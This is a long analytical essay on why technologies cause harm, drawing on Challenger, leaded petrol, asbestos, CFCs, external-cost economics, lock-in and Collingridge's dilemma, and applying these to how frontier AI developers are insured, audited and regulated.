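Normalisation explains why people stop seeing a danger, but it doesn't fully explain why their work keeps moving closer to it. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen offered an explanation in a 1997 paper on risk management. He pictured everyday work as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. The organisation goes broke if the point crosses the first, the staff have more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and accidents happen if it crosses the third.

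Managers push work away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and staff push it away from the second by finding easier ways to do things. Both tend to move it towards the third. People can tell when they are near the first two, because they see the accounts and feel tired. They get little or no warning of the third, especially in a system with several layers of protection, because one layer can fail without any visible effect while the others hold. For example, when the first O-ring failed on the April 1985 flight, the second held and the shuttle landed safely. In Rasmussen's model, this drift doesn't require anyone to be reckless, since each step can be a sensible local saving of money or effort.

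Like Perrow's chart of systems, the model is hard to test if no one can locate the boundary before an accident. But it does predict that safety margins will shrink under pressure to cut costs and effort unless something counters that pressure. Researchers could check this by recording the margins over time, including in organisations that have no accident.

*Common reverberations of introducing AI* (Allspaw, 2026) describes how a similar drift might happen among programmers who use AI to write code. They learn its typical mistakes and make private rules to guard against them, such as never letting it change the code that controls who can log in. From a distance the work seems to be going smoothly, so managers expect more of it, and the programmers review each piece less carefully. When a serious fault gets through, people blame the programmer who should have caught it. Allspaw says he constructed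 these cases to see whether the pattern was plausible, so they are not evidence that it is common.

### Six lessons for AI developers

*Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll, Smart, Geiger and Jacobs, makes the fullest attempt to apply this tradition to AI. It proposes six "unlearned lessons" and matches each to past disasters and to something AI developers do:

| Lesson | Past disasters | Matching practice in AI |
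|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | Challenger; Three Mile Island | Treating benchmark scores as proof of safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Rewarding releases and growth, and giving safety reviewers no veto |
| Permanent rush cultures | Chernobyl; the submarine USS Scorpion | Talking of an "AI race" and releasing trial versions for essential uses |
| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank; Facebook | Sidelining research on harms, or routing it through lawyers and publicists |
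| Safe components do not imply safe systems | Chernobyl; cybersecurity incidents | Relying on filters and on models that guard other models |
| Kick the can | Uber crash; Air France 447; Chernobyl | Holding users and human reviewers responsible for failures |

Some of the disasters fit their lessons closely. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX was safe because it had worked in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in ways that pilots did not know about. At Silicon Valley Bank, the risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank. The Scorpion is a weaker example. The US Navy cut safety work from the submarine's last overhaul to get it back to sea sooner, but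 nobody has established why it sank.

The evidence about AI developers is thinner. Kroll and colleagues' example of poor risk perception is a system that used the past cost of patients' care to predict which of them needed extra care. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients who were equally ill, so the system underestimated their needs. Its developers were worried about bias but still missed this, and their failure to see the risk had nothing to do with benchmarks. The evidence on how companies handle bad news comes from Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, who testified that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effect on teenage girls. Facebook builds AI, but her testimony concerned a social network's ranking system.

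The Uber crash supports the last lesson, because prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Kroll and colleagues say the car failed to recognise the victim, which conflicts with Zwetsloot and Dafoe's account. If the disabled brake caused the crash, the case belongs under incentives at least as much as here.

In interviews and other studies, some people who work on AI report that their organisation's structure and incentives get in their way, and others struggle to connect controls on single components with hazards in the whole system. These findings further support the second and fifth lessons. The claim that AI development has a rush culture rests mostly on general remarks about the technology industry and on the analogy with Chernobyl and the Scorpion. Kroll and colleagues claim that the studies "validate" their lessons as the main barriers to safety, which is too strong.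 The studies show that several of the conditions exist, but they don't compare AI companies that have them with companies that don't, or show that removing them reduces harm.

The six lessons reflect a broader thesis that AI is not too new for safety science to handle. Kroll and colleagues point out that large technology companies already use a discipline called site reliability engineering to keep complicated, constantly changing services running. Managers agree in advance how much downtime is acceptable, and teams that exceed it delay new features. This is good evidence that software can be managed with such discipline. But companies have their own reason to prevent outages, which cost them money. Kroll and colleagues accept that where safety conflicts with a firm's interests, regulation may be needed to give the firm a motive.

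They also leave open whether Leveson's method of hazard analysis will work for systems whose behaviour comes from training instead of written procedures. That is a large exception to the claim that AI is nothing new. The lessons about organisations could still apply in full, because a company can suppress bad news about any product.

Kroll and colleagues reject existential risk as a framing. They argue that talking about AI as a disaster in itself, or about systems nobody has built, distracts from how harm arises in real systems. They have a point, since engineers can't trace the interactions in a system that hasn't been designed. But their argument is about where to direct attention, and it gives no reason to think an existential catastrophe is unlikely. Their own method also leaves room for one, since engineers who follow Leveson could include human extinction in their list of losses to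 prevent. Turner also counted reluctance to fear the worst among the causes of disaster.

### Whether the hazard was really known

Kroll and colleagues say that the hazards behind disasters were well known, and that social, political and economic pressures kept people from acting on them. They call it a misconception that disasters are freak events caused by unforeseeable interactions. If they are right, the accidents were preventable, and Perrow's word "inevitable" does not apply to them. Yet Kroll and colleagues take their fifth lesson from Perrow and illustrate it with Chernobyl, which Perrow did not count as a normal accident.

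The two accounts are closer than they sound. In a passage that Bills and colleagues quote, Perrow says most accidents in risky systems come from a major, preventable failure, and only a "substantial minority" from unexpected interactions. So the dispute is partly about how large that minority is. Three Mile Island could support either account, since three of its four failures had happened before but nobody had foreseen their combined effect.

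To decide whether a hazard was known, an investigator needs records from before the accident. A memo that describes how the harm actually came about, as Boisjoly's largely did six months before the Challenger disaster, is strong evidence that it was. A general complaint about haste or budgets is weak evidence, because it would fit almost any failure. The best evidence for Perrow's view would be a disaster in an organisation that had time and money and welcomed bad news, and whose engineers had searched hard for hazards without finding the combination of failures that caused it.

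Even specific warnings look clearer once people know the outcome. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre, reports that the Commission concluded managers "had known (or should have known)" the joints were hazardous. Documents can prove that managers knew, but deciding whether they should have known requires a judgment about what the evidence meant at the time. The evidence on temperature was less clear than the Commission's count makes it appear.

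That count covers only the joints between segments, the kind that failed. It also includes a warm flight whose boosters sank and could not be inspected. Without that flight, 3 of 19 warm flights had damage in those joints. If temperature made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 250 chance that all four cold flights were among the damaged ones. But rings in the nozzle joints had also shown damage or heating in warm weather. Counting both kinds of joint, 10 of the 19 warm flights were affected, and the chance rises to about 1 in 9. All four cold flights also came after technicians raised the pressure of the leak test, which was another possible explanation for the damage. Thiokol already considered the segment joints the greater risk, so an analyst had good reason to look at them separately, though this is much easier to think of when one knows which joint failed.

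Turner warned against judging decision-makers too harshly with hindsight, and observed that inquiries turn a confused problem into a tidy one. Perrow's complaint that inquiries leave out comparable systems with no accident also applies to warnings. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 engineering projects ended in disaster, and engineers had given warnings in all 10. An inquiry into those 10 would find that a warning always came first. But if engineers had given similar warnings in 200 of the other 990 projects, only 10 of the 210 projects with warnings, or about 5 per cent, ended in disaster. That risk may be ample reason to stop a launch, but managers who ignored such warnings would avoid disaster about 95 per cent of the time, and each success would make the next warning easier to ignore.

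Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked in *Averting Catastrophe* why risky civilian technologies in the United States, such as nuclear power and toxic chemicals, had produced close calls but no catastrophe, and whether the reason was luck or deliberate effort. Studies of AI developers need a similar comparison, which depends on records of warnings that were not followed by harm as well as those that were. Aviation and medicine collect some of these records through schemes that protect people who report hazards, and Kroll and colleagues recommend such schemes as a model for AI.

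## Technologies chosen by those who gain and paid for by others

The managers who approved the Challenger launch worked for organisations that stood to gain from flying on time, while the seven crew members bore the worst of the danger. Economists use the term "external cost" for a cost that falls on people who did not decide on the activity. Many writers think that external costs, or the power to impose them, explain more technological harm than complexity or habit does.

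### How an external cost changes a decision

Suppose a factory sells a chemical at the world price of $100 a tonne. The first tonne costs almost nothing to make, and each further tonne costs $1 more than the one before. The owner makes 100 tonnes, because any further tonne would cost more to make than it sells for. Sales bring in $10,000 and production costs about $5,000, so the owner makes a profit of about $5,000.

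Each tonne also does $40 of damage to people living downstream, or $4,000 in all. If the government charges the owner $40 a tonne, making more than 60 tonnes is no longer profitable. Without the charge, the owner makes another 40 tonnes, which earn $800 in profit but do $1,600 of damage, a net loss of $800.

| Charge per tonne | Tonnes made | Profit before the charge | Damage | Gain to everyone together |
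|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $5,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| $5 | 95 | $4,988 | $3,800 | $1,188 |
| $40 | 60 | $4,200 | $2,400 | $1,800 |

(The charge itself only moves money from the owner to the government, so it does not affect the last column.)

The British economist Arthur Pigou proposed charges of this kind in 1920. Ronald Coase replied in 1960 that the factory and its neighbours could reach the same result by bargaining, if bargaining cost them little. Such bargaining is plausible between two farmers who share a stream, but not among the millions of people who breathe a city's air.

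In the $5 row, the government underestimates the damage, so most of the waste remains and the owner ends up about $2,700 better off than under the correct charge. Whoever profits from an external cost therefore has a good reason to spend money influencing how other people measure it.

### Leaded petrol

Early car engines knocked, meaning some of the fuel exploded at the wrong moment and wasted power. A team under Thomas Midgley at General Motors' laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that the compound tetraethyl lead stopped the knocking. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, dates the discovery to 9 December 1921. A penny's worth treated a gallon of fuel, and Midgley calculated in 1923 that the company could make about $36 million a year from it.

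Doctors had known for centuries that lead was a poison. In October 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang in the air of busy streets. According to *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985), one official wanted experiments, but the head of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year and suggested relying on industry for data. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had done experiments, but that the company was confident the average street would be almost free of lead. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923.

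General Motors expected people to distrust a study it ran itself, so it paid the federal Bureau of Mines to carry one out. The first agreement, in September 1923, left the Bureau fairly free to report its final conclusions. In June 1924 the company gained the right to comment on manuscripts before publication. Two months later the Ethyl Corporation, which General Motors and its partners had just set up to sell the additive, asked for and got the right to approve them, which let it veto a government study of its own product. The Bureau had also agreed to keep quiet while the work went on, but when the early results looked favourable, a General Motors research director passed them to the American Medical Association.

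In late October 1924, workers who made the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway refinery in New Jersey began to hallucinate and turn violent. Five died within days. Rosner and Markowitz count another 35 with severe poisoning, out of 49 people in the plant, while Kovarik puts the eventual toll at seven dead and 33 in hospital. Workers had already died at two other plants. At one of them, a DuPont works, reporters later found more than 300 poisonings over two years. Midgley, who had taken a long holiday in Florida a year earlier to recover from lead poisoning, blamed careless workers and washed his hands in the additive in front of journalists to show that it was safe.

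The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines reported that exhaust from leaded petrol posed little danger to the public. The Bureau had exposed animals to the exhaust. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead, objected that the cages were well ventilated and that the experimenters had not let lead dust build up.

New York City and several states banned leaded petrol, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference in Washington. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the lead additive an "apparent gift of God". The companies also said that nothing else could reduce engine knock, but Kovarik shows that they knew of alternatives. Midgley had written in 1922 that alcohol and benzene reduced knock, and four months after the conference Howard privately described benzene blends as equal or superior to leaded petrol. Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, thought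 companies should have to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Most of the public health officials disagreed because they considered it unfair to ban a useful product without proof that it hurt people.

Ethyl suspended sales while a committee of university scientists investigated. After seven months and a study of 252 men, the committee reported no good grounds for a ban. It also warned that longer exposure might be harmful and urged Congress to pay for further research, which never happened. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director, took over the subject with industry funding and taught that lead did no harm below a threshold, which he set for adults at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood. Doctors used his figures to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980.

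The committee was independent of the industry but still misjudged the danger. It had little time, and nobody understood the disease well. Its estimate of how much lead people would breathe also relied on a test from Ethyl's own laboratory, which suggested that most of the lead stayed in the engine. The industry's control of the evidence probably mattered most after 1926, when the scientists who had asked for more research went back to their universities and only Ethyl kept paying for it. The serious challenge came from an outsider, the geochemist Clair Patterson, who kept finding lead in his samples while trying to measure the age of the Earth. In 1965 he argued that almost all the lead in the air came from human activity, and he lost research funding over it.

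By then the incentives were shifting too. General Motors sold its share of Ethyl in 1962. After Congress ordered deep cuts in exhaust fumes in 1970, General Motors favoured the catalytic converter, a device that lead ruins. Ethyl sued to stop the government from reducing lead in petrol and lost in 1976, when a court held that regulators did not have to prove actual harm first. The average lead level in young American children's blood fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996. Manufacturers were also taking lead out of paint and food cans in those years, so the cuts to lead in petrol do not account for the whole fall.

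Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. In *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021), the UN Environment Programme estimated that ending its use would prevent more than 1.2 million premature deaths and save $2.45 trillion a year. Those figures come from models and could be well off, but even if they are ten times too high, the harm far exceeds the $36 million a year that Midgley had hoped for.

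### Power as the cause

External cost explains why Ethyl wanted to sell lead. It doesn't explain why Ethyl got its way, and several writers answer that with power.

Langdon Winner's essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) argues that people settle political questions by choosing technologies, often without admitting it. His famous example is that Robert Moses built low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep buses out, but the evidence for this is weak, and Moses's motive remains uncertain. The story rests largely on what one of Moses's aides told a biographer. The sociologist Bernward Joerges pointed out in 1999 that the rules already barred buses from those parkways, so Moses didn't need low bridges, and that people could reach the beaches by other roads. But the historian Thomas Campanella later measured the bridges on one of the parkways and found them lower than those on comparable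 roads nearby.

Winner's better example is a tomato-harvesting machine that researchers at the University of California began developing in the late 1940s. Only big farms could afford it. The number of growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and Winner estimates that about 32,000 jobs had been lost by the late 1970s. The researchers and large growers brought this about without plotting it, by repeatedly solving each other's problems while the farmworkers had no say.

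*Power and Progress* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, extends the argument to a thousand years of history. Better mills in medieval England enriched landowners and the Church but did little for peasants. In the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, output grew much faster than wages. Wages caught up later in the nineteenth century, after workers had unions and more of them could vote. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that whoever directs innovation decides who benefits, and that who directs it depends on whose vision of the future others find persuasive. The later rise in wages suggests that the harm shrank because workers gained power, but it can't show how much was due to that power, because later technologies such as railways also created many new jobs, which Acemoglu and Johnson themselves consider important.

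Lost wages also differ from lead in the air. When a machine replaces a farmworker, the worker may lose less than growers and shoppers gain. That can be very unjust, but it need not be a waste like the $800. Winner and the two economists mostly explain who benefits from a technology, which is a separate question from why people adopt technologies that do more harm than good overall.

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies how societies collapse, argues, most fully in *Goliath's Curse* (2025), that a few powerful states and companies produce most catastrophic risk. Nuclear weapons fit this claim well, since the United States and Russia own nearly nine-tenths of the world's warheads. For climate change, people often cite a 2017 report that traced 71 per cent of industrial greenhouse emissions since 1988 to 100 fuel producers, but most of those emissions came from customers burning the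 fuel. Kemp's claim is useful for deciding whom to regulate but weaker as an explanation, because only a large organisation can build a nuclear arsenal, and different leaders facing the same rival might have built one too.

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the phrase "organised irresponsibility" for a situation in which institutions jointly produce a danger and their rules prevent anyone from being held responsible for it. Courts want proof that one polluter injured one person. If ten factories emit the same chemical, each can blame the other nine, so liability can fall as pollution rises. Every driver who bought leaded petrol added a trace of lead to the air, and no child could have shown whose lead they had breathed in. Beck and Kemp can both be right, since an identifiable company may have created the danger and still avoid being held liable.

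There are two objections to treating power as the universal cause. First, many harms have no powerful beneficiary. The World Health Organization estimates that smoke from household cooking fires kills around three million people a year, and the people who light the fires are mostly the ones who breathe the smoke. They lack cleaner fuel, and nobody profits from keeping it from them. Second, state-owned industries polluted badly without shareholders. Soviet planners drained most of the Aral Sea to irrigate cotton, and East Germany's state power stations made its air some of the dirtiest in Europe.

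The second reply refutes the claim that private profit is to blame, but not the broader claim that technologies cause harm when the people who gain from them are not the ones harmed. A Soviet planner with a cotton target gains by meeting it and doesn't live beside the dry seabed. If anything, the Soviet cases support the idea that harm grows where the people who bear it cannot object. The cooking fires are the exception, and they show that power does not explain every technological harm.

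### Who decides about frontier AI, and who would pay

A few companies decide when to train and release the most capable AI models. Sellers reported in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* (30 November 2026) that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had delayed training its next model and wanted mandatory checks on AI. Anthropic differs in this from Ethyl, which fought regulation for decades, but the delay was still Anthropic's own choice.

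Some AI harms may have no single person or company responsible for them. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) sorts large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable. Its category "diffusion of responsibility" is close to Beck's idea. The example it gives is the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading programs from many firms interacted and wiped out over $1 trillion in minutes, most of which was later recovered. Another category, "willful indifference", covers creators who expect harm as a side effect of profit and go ahead anyway. Whether leaded petrol belongs in that category depends on what Midgley and his employers believed. The same test applies to an AI company, so its internal test results and memos are important evidence.

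Anthropic has said a lot publicly about the dangers of AI, partly because a company that sells shares must disclose its risks. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes the company's warning that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers who specialise in AI put the largest developers' potential liabilities in the tens of billions of dollars or more, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, while the reinsurer Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million. Businesses that only use AI are losing cover too. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* cites a review that found insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states by mid-2026.

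This matters because an insurance premium can work like the charge on the factory. If an insurer tests models and charges more to cover dangerous ones, their developers have a reason to fix them. If no insurer will cover a model, the developer pays for the harm out of its own assets, and the victims bear any losses beyond that.

If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose only what it has, so its own expected loss is $100 million, and others bear the remaining nine-tenths even if every victim sues and wins. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. AI executives also have strong reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill them, but an executive who owns a large share of the company would receive a large share of the gain while having only one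 of the eight billion lives at stake.

Legislators disagree on liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that a state senator introduced in February, would free developers of frontier models from liability for critical harms that they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, even if they were careless, provided they publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. The European Union's new product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, instead makes it easier to hold developers liable. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect, or its link to an injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This partly answers Beck, at least for individuals who suffer injury or property damage. But the European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

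The EU can also act before anyone is hurt. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The American officials who worried about lead in 1922 had no comparable power and depended on the company for data.

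Illinois took a different approach with SB 315, which its governor signed on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require independent safety audits of frontier models. The law takes effect in January 2027, and yearly audits begin in 2028 for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and may not punish safety staff who disclose serious dangers.

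These rules would have outlawed the contract between Ethyl and the Bureau of Mines, but the developer keeps a good deal of control. It chooses and pays the auditor, writes the safety framework at the centre of the audit, and sends the state a redacted copy of the report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, yet the largest penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with billions in revenue, that resembles the $5 charge more than the $40 one. Victims cannot sue under the law itself.

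Congress could still override it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would originally have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. In November 2026 one of its sponsors, Lori Trahan, published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws stand (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Her Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

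## Harm discovered after a technology is entrenched

A government can tax or audit a harm only after somebody has noticed it, and by then people may have built homes, factories and habits around the technology that causes it. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. He concluded that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

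The dilemma combines two problems, ignorance and entrenchment. They need different remedies, and a technology can have one without the other.

### How a technology becomes hard to change

Collingridge called the cost of correcting a mistaken decision its "control cost". He thought people could often predict a high control cost from long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and a need for specialised infrastructure. He found these features in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the space shuttle. The same features can make a technology cheaper to run, so staying flexible usually means giving up some efficiency. For cases where nobody knows the control cost, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs and keeping several open.

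He also described a trap he called the hedging circle. Electricity planners fear shortages, so they forecast generous growth in demand and build power stations to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply and use more electricity. The forecast then looks correct, and the planners build more of the same kind of power station.

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that chance can decide which technology becomes entrenched. The model depends on increasing returns, meaning that a technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for example because its makers improve it with experience.

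Suppose firms are replacing worn-out machines one at a time, and each buyer is equally likely to be small or large. They choose between two new machines, which are worth this many points to the first buyer:

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| **Small firm** | 10 | 7 |
| **Large firm** | 3 | 10 |

Each sale of a machine adds 2 points to its value for every later buyer. If the first two buyers happen to be large firms, both buy B. B is then worth 7 + 4 = 11 points to a small firm and A only 10, so everyone buys B from then on. If the first four buyers happen to be small firms, they all buy A. A is then worth 3 + 8 = 11 points to a large firm and B only 10, so everyone buys A from then on.

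In general, B wins once it is two sales ahead, and A wins once it is four ahead. Until then, each sale is equally likely to go to either machine, so A's chance of winning is 2/(2 + 4), or one in three. B is the better machine for the firms as a group because its starting value averages 8.5 points across the two kinds of firm, compared with 6.5 for A. The firms therefore end up with the worse machine a third of the time, even though every buyer chose sensibly.

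The example also shows how the cost of control rises. At the start, a small firm would buy B if given a subsidy of 4 points. After 50 sales of A and none of B, even a large firm would need more than 93 points.

In an earlier version of the paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur contrasts this with diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power becomes more expensive as it spreads, because engineers use the best dam sites first. Such technologies tend to share a market, early accidents average out, and a small subsidy can shift the shares. For simplicity, the model assumes that buyers cannot wait to see what others do and that nobody owns either machine. An owner could sell the first few machines at a loss to get ahead.

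Economists dispute how often an inferior technology wins this way. IIASA, the Austrian research institute where Arthur developed the model, cites the usual examples of the QWERTY keyboard and VHS videotape, which supposedly beat better rivals. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis challenged the keyboard story in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Much of the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout came from its inventor or from a wartime navy study that he may have been involved in, and a government test in 1956 found no benefit in retraining typists. VHS tapes could record for longer than Betamax tapes, and many buyers cared more about recording time than picture quality.

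According to a sceptical article on FindLaw, lock-in matters to economists only if a better alternative exists, people know about it, and switching would not cost much. Few cases may pass that test. But the last condition excludes the situation that worried Collingridge, in which switching has become very expensive. A city heated by coal may be right to keep its boilers for another winter because new ones are expensive, but its residents will still breathe the smoke. The dispute over QWERTY therefore weakens the claim that markets often choose the wrong technology, but it hardly affects the claim that technologies become hard to remove.

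### How long people ignored warnings

People usually know something about a new technology. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that a new machine may cause harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine still burns fuel, and chemists can predict what its exhaust will contain. The article argues that industrial countries have controlled many such risks well, though often only after the technology had spread. The hardest cases involved a previously unknown mechanism of harm, such as the chemistry that turns car exhaust into smog, which a researcher in Los Angeles identified in the 1950s.

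The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) tries to learn from late discoveries of harm through 14 histories of hazards, including asbestos, benzene and several other chemicals. The editors chose well-known hazards whose effects scientists by then understood. They asked each author when the first credible scientific warning came, what regulators did, what losses their action or inaction caused, and what others could learn from it. Most of the authors had taken part in the events they described, as the report acknowledges.

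Britain took about a century to ban asbestos fully after the first warning. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a factory inspector, reported that asbestos dust had injured people and that its particles were jagged like glass. In 1998 the British government decided to ban white asbestos, the last type still in use. Around that time, asbestos was killing about 3,000 people a year in Britain, and researchers expected it to cause 250,000 to 400,000 cancers in western Europe over the following 35 years. Regulating benzene took almost as long. Doctors reported in 1897 that it was poisoning workers, and the United States adopted a limit of one part per million for workplace air in 1987.

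These intervals depend on what counts as a warning and what counts as action. An inspector's report in 1898 justified an investigation but gave only weak grounds for a ban. Britain also introduced rules on dust in asbestos factories in 1931, though they covered only some of the workers at risk. Even so, Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, wrote in 1934 that people had "badly missed" opportunities to discover and prevent the disease (quoted in Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos*). The delay was still 64 years when measured from Legge's remark.

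The agency's second volume, *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury, the insecticide DDT and other cases, which the editors chose with scientific advisers. It attributes the delays to the novelty of the problems, poor evaluation of evidence, opposition from companies and established scientists, and institutions that favoured the status quo. Only the first two are forms of ignorance. The fish stocks that *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses show how the two halves of the dilemma can interact. Nobody knows exactly how much fishing a stock can survive, and people who profit from fishing press governments to assume it can survive a lot.

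### Counting the false alarms

Both volumes mostly describe hazards that proved real, so they can make warnings look more reliable than they are, as disaster inquiries can. Judging a policy of acting early also requires knowing how often governments acted on warnings that turned out to be wrong.

The first volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless regulation but found none they considered suitable. For the second volume, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 alleged cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, mostly from books and reports by critics of regulation. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists were later at least 67 per cent confident that it did not exist.

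Only four of the 88 cases met the definition. About a third were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, critics had considered only one of several risks, or action against one risk had created another.

The four false alarms were these:

- In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize, because it wrongly expected a crop disease to return.
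- In 1976 the US government set out to vaccinate the whole population against swine flu after an outbreak among soldiers in New Jersey. About 40 million people had the vaccine, some died as an unintended result, and the epidemic never came.
- In 1977 the United States required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials wrongly believed caused cancer in people.
- American regulators were slow to allow food irradiation, which kills germs in food.

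Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved restrictions on a product or process, which are what people usually mean when they complain about excessive caution.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms "is misplaced", but their count cannot support that. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that an earlier version of the review classed highly uncertain risks as real, for example by treating a statistical association as proof of cause. Their definition of a false alarm also excludes some harmful scares. British vaccination rates fell after a small 1998 study wrongly linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, but Hansen and Tickner do not count this because no regulator restricted the vaccine. A false alarm can also be hard to expose once regulators have acted on it, because few people go on using a banned substance and companies have less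 reason to pay for studies of its safety.

Some of the unsettled cases may also turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner count brain cancer from mobile phones as unsettled, but a 2024 review commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link. Most importantly, a list of complaints about regulation is not a random sample of regulations, so it can't be used to calculate how often precaution goes wrong. Hansen and Tickner's review does show that many stock examples of overreaction are bad examples.

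### Asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons

For more than 40 years, by contrast, nobody had a good reason to think chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were dangerous. Thomas Midgley, who had also developed leaded petrol, helped introduce them in 1928 as a safer replacement for the poisonous gases in refrigerators. They do not burn and are barely toxic, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam as well. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

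The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1977. British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs were causing the loss. The treaty at first required industrial countries to halve their CFC use by 1999. As the evidence grew stronger and substitutes improved, governments tightened the treaty, and those countries stopped nearly all production by 1996. CHE (2013), an environmental health network, cites a UN estimate that the action begun in 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataract cases.

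The harm from CFCs went unrecognized for decades, but action came 13 years after the first warning. Action on asbestos was slow even though the warning came early. This difference needs explaining, because a new mechanism of harm usually makes control harder.

One likely reason is that CFCs were less entrenched than they looked. Spray cans were a large part of the market and could use other gases or a pump instead. A small number of chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they could hope to sell the substitutes too. Asbestos producers had no similar prospect. A ban on new asbestos also doesn't remove what builders have already installed. Gee and Greenberg describe a surgeon who died at 47 from an asbestos cancer after exposure to damaged pipe insulation in tunnels under a London hospital.

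This supports the idea that entrenchment matters, but the two cases cannot isolate its effect because they also differ in who was harmed and when. Ozone loss threatened people in every country, including those whose governments had to act, while asbestos mainly injured workers, often decades after they had breathed the dust. The Montreal Protocol does show one way to ease the dilemma, since governments began with limited cuts while the science was incomplete and wrote the treaty so that they could tighten it later.

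### Does either half apply to AI?

Ignorance as a cause of harm clearly applies to AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among technologies that are hard to control because one name covers many capabilities with different dangers. Some are familiar, such as fraud or pollution from power stations that supply data centres. Others depend on how people change their behaviour, and may not be visible until millions have used AI for years.

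Developers replace AI models before long-term studies of their effects can be finished. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and had reached Opus 5.5 by September. OpenAI moved from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in 13 months. A five-year study of children who learn to write with an AI model would report on a model that its developer had replaced several times. Researchers could still learn something about AI in general, but each new model may behave in ways that no earlier study covered.

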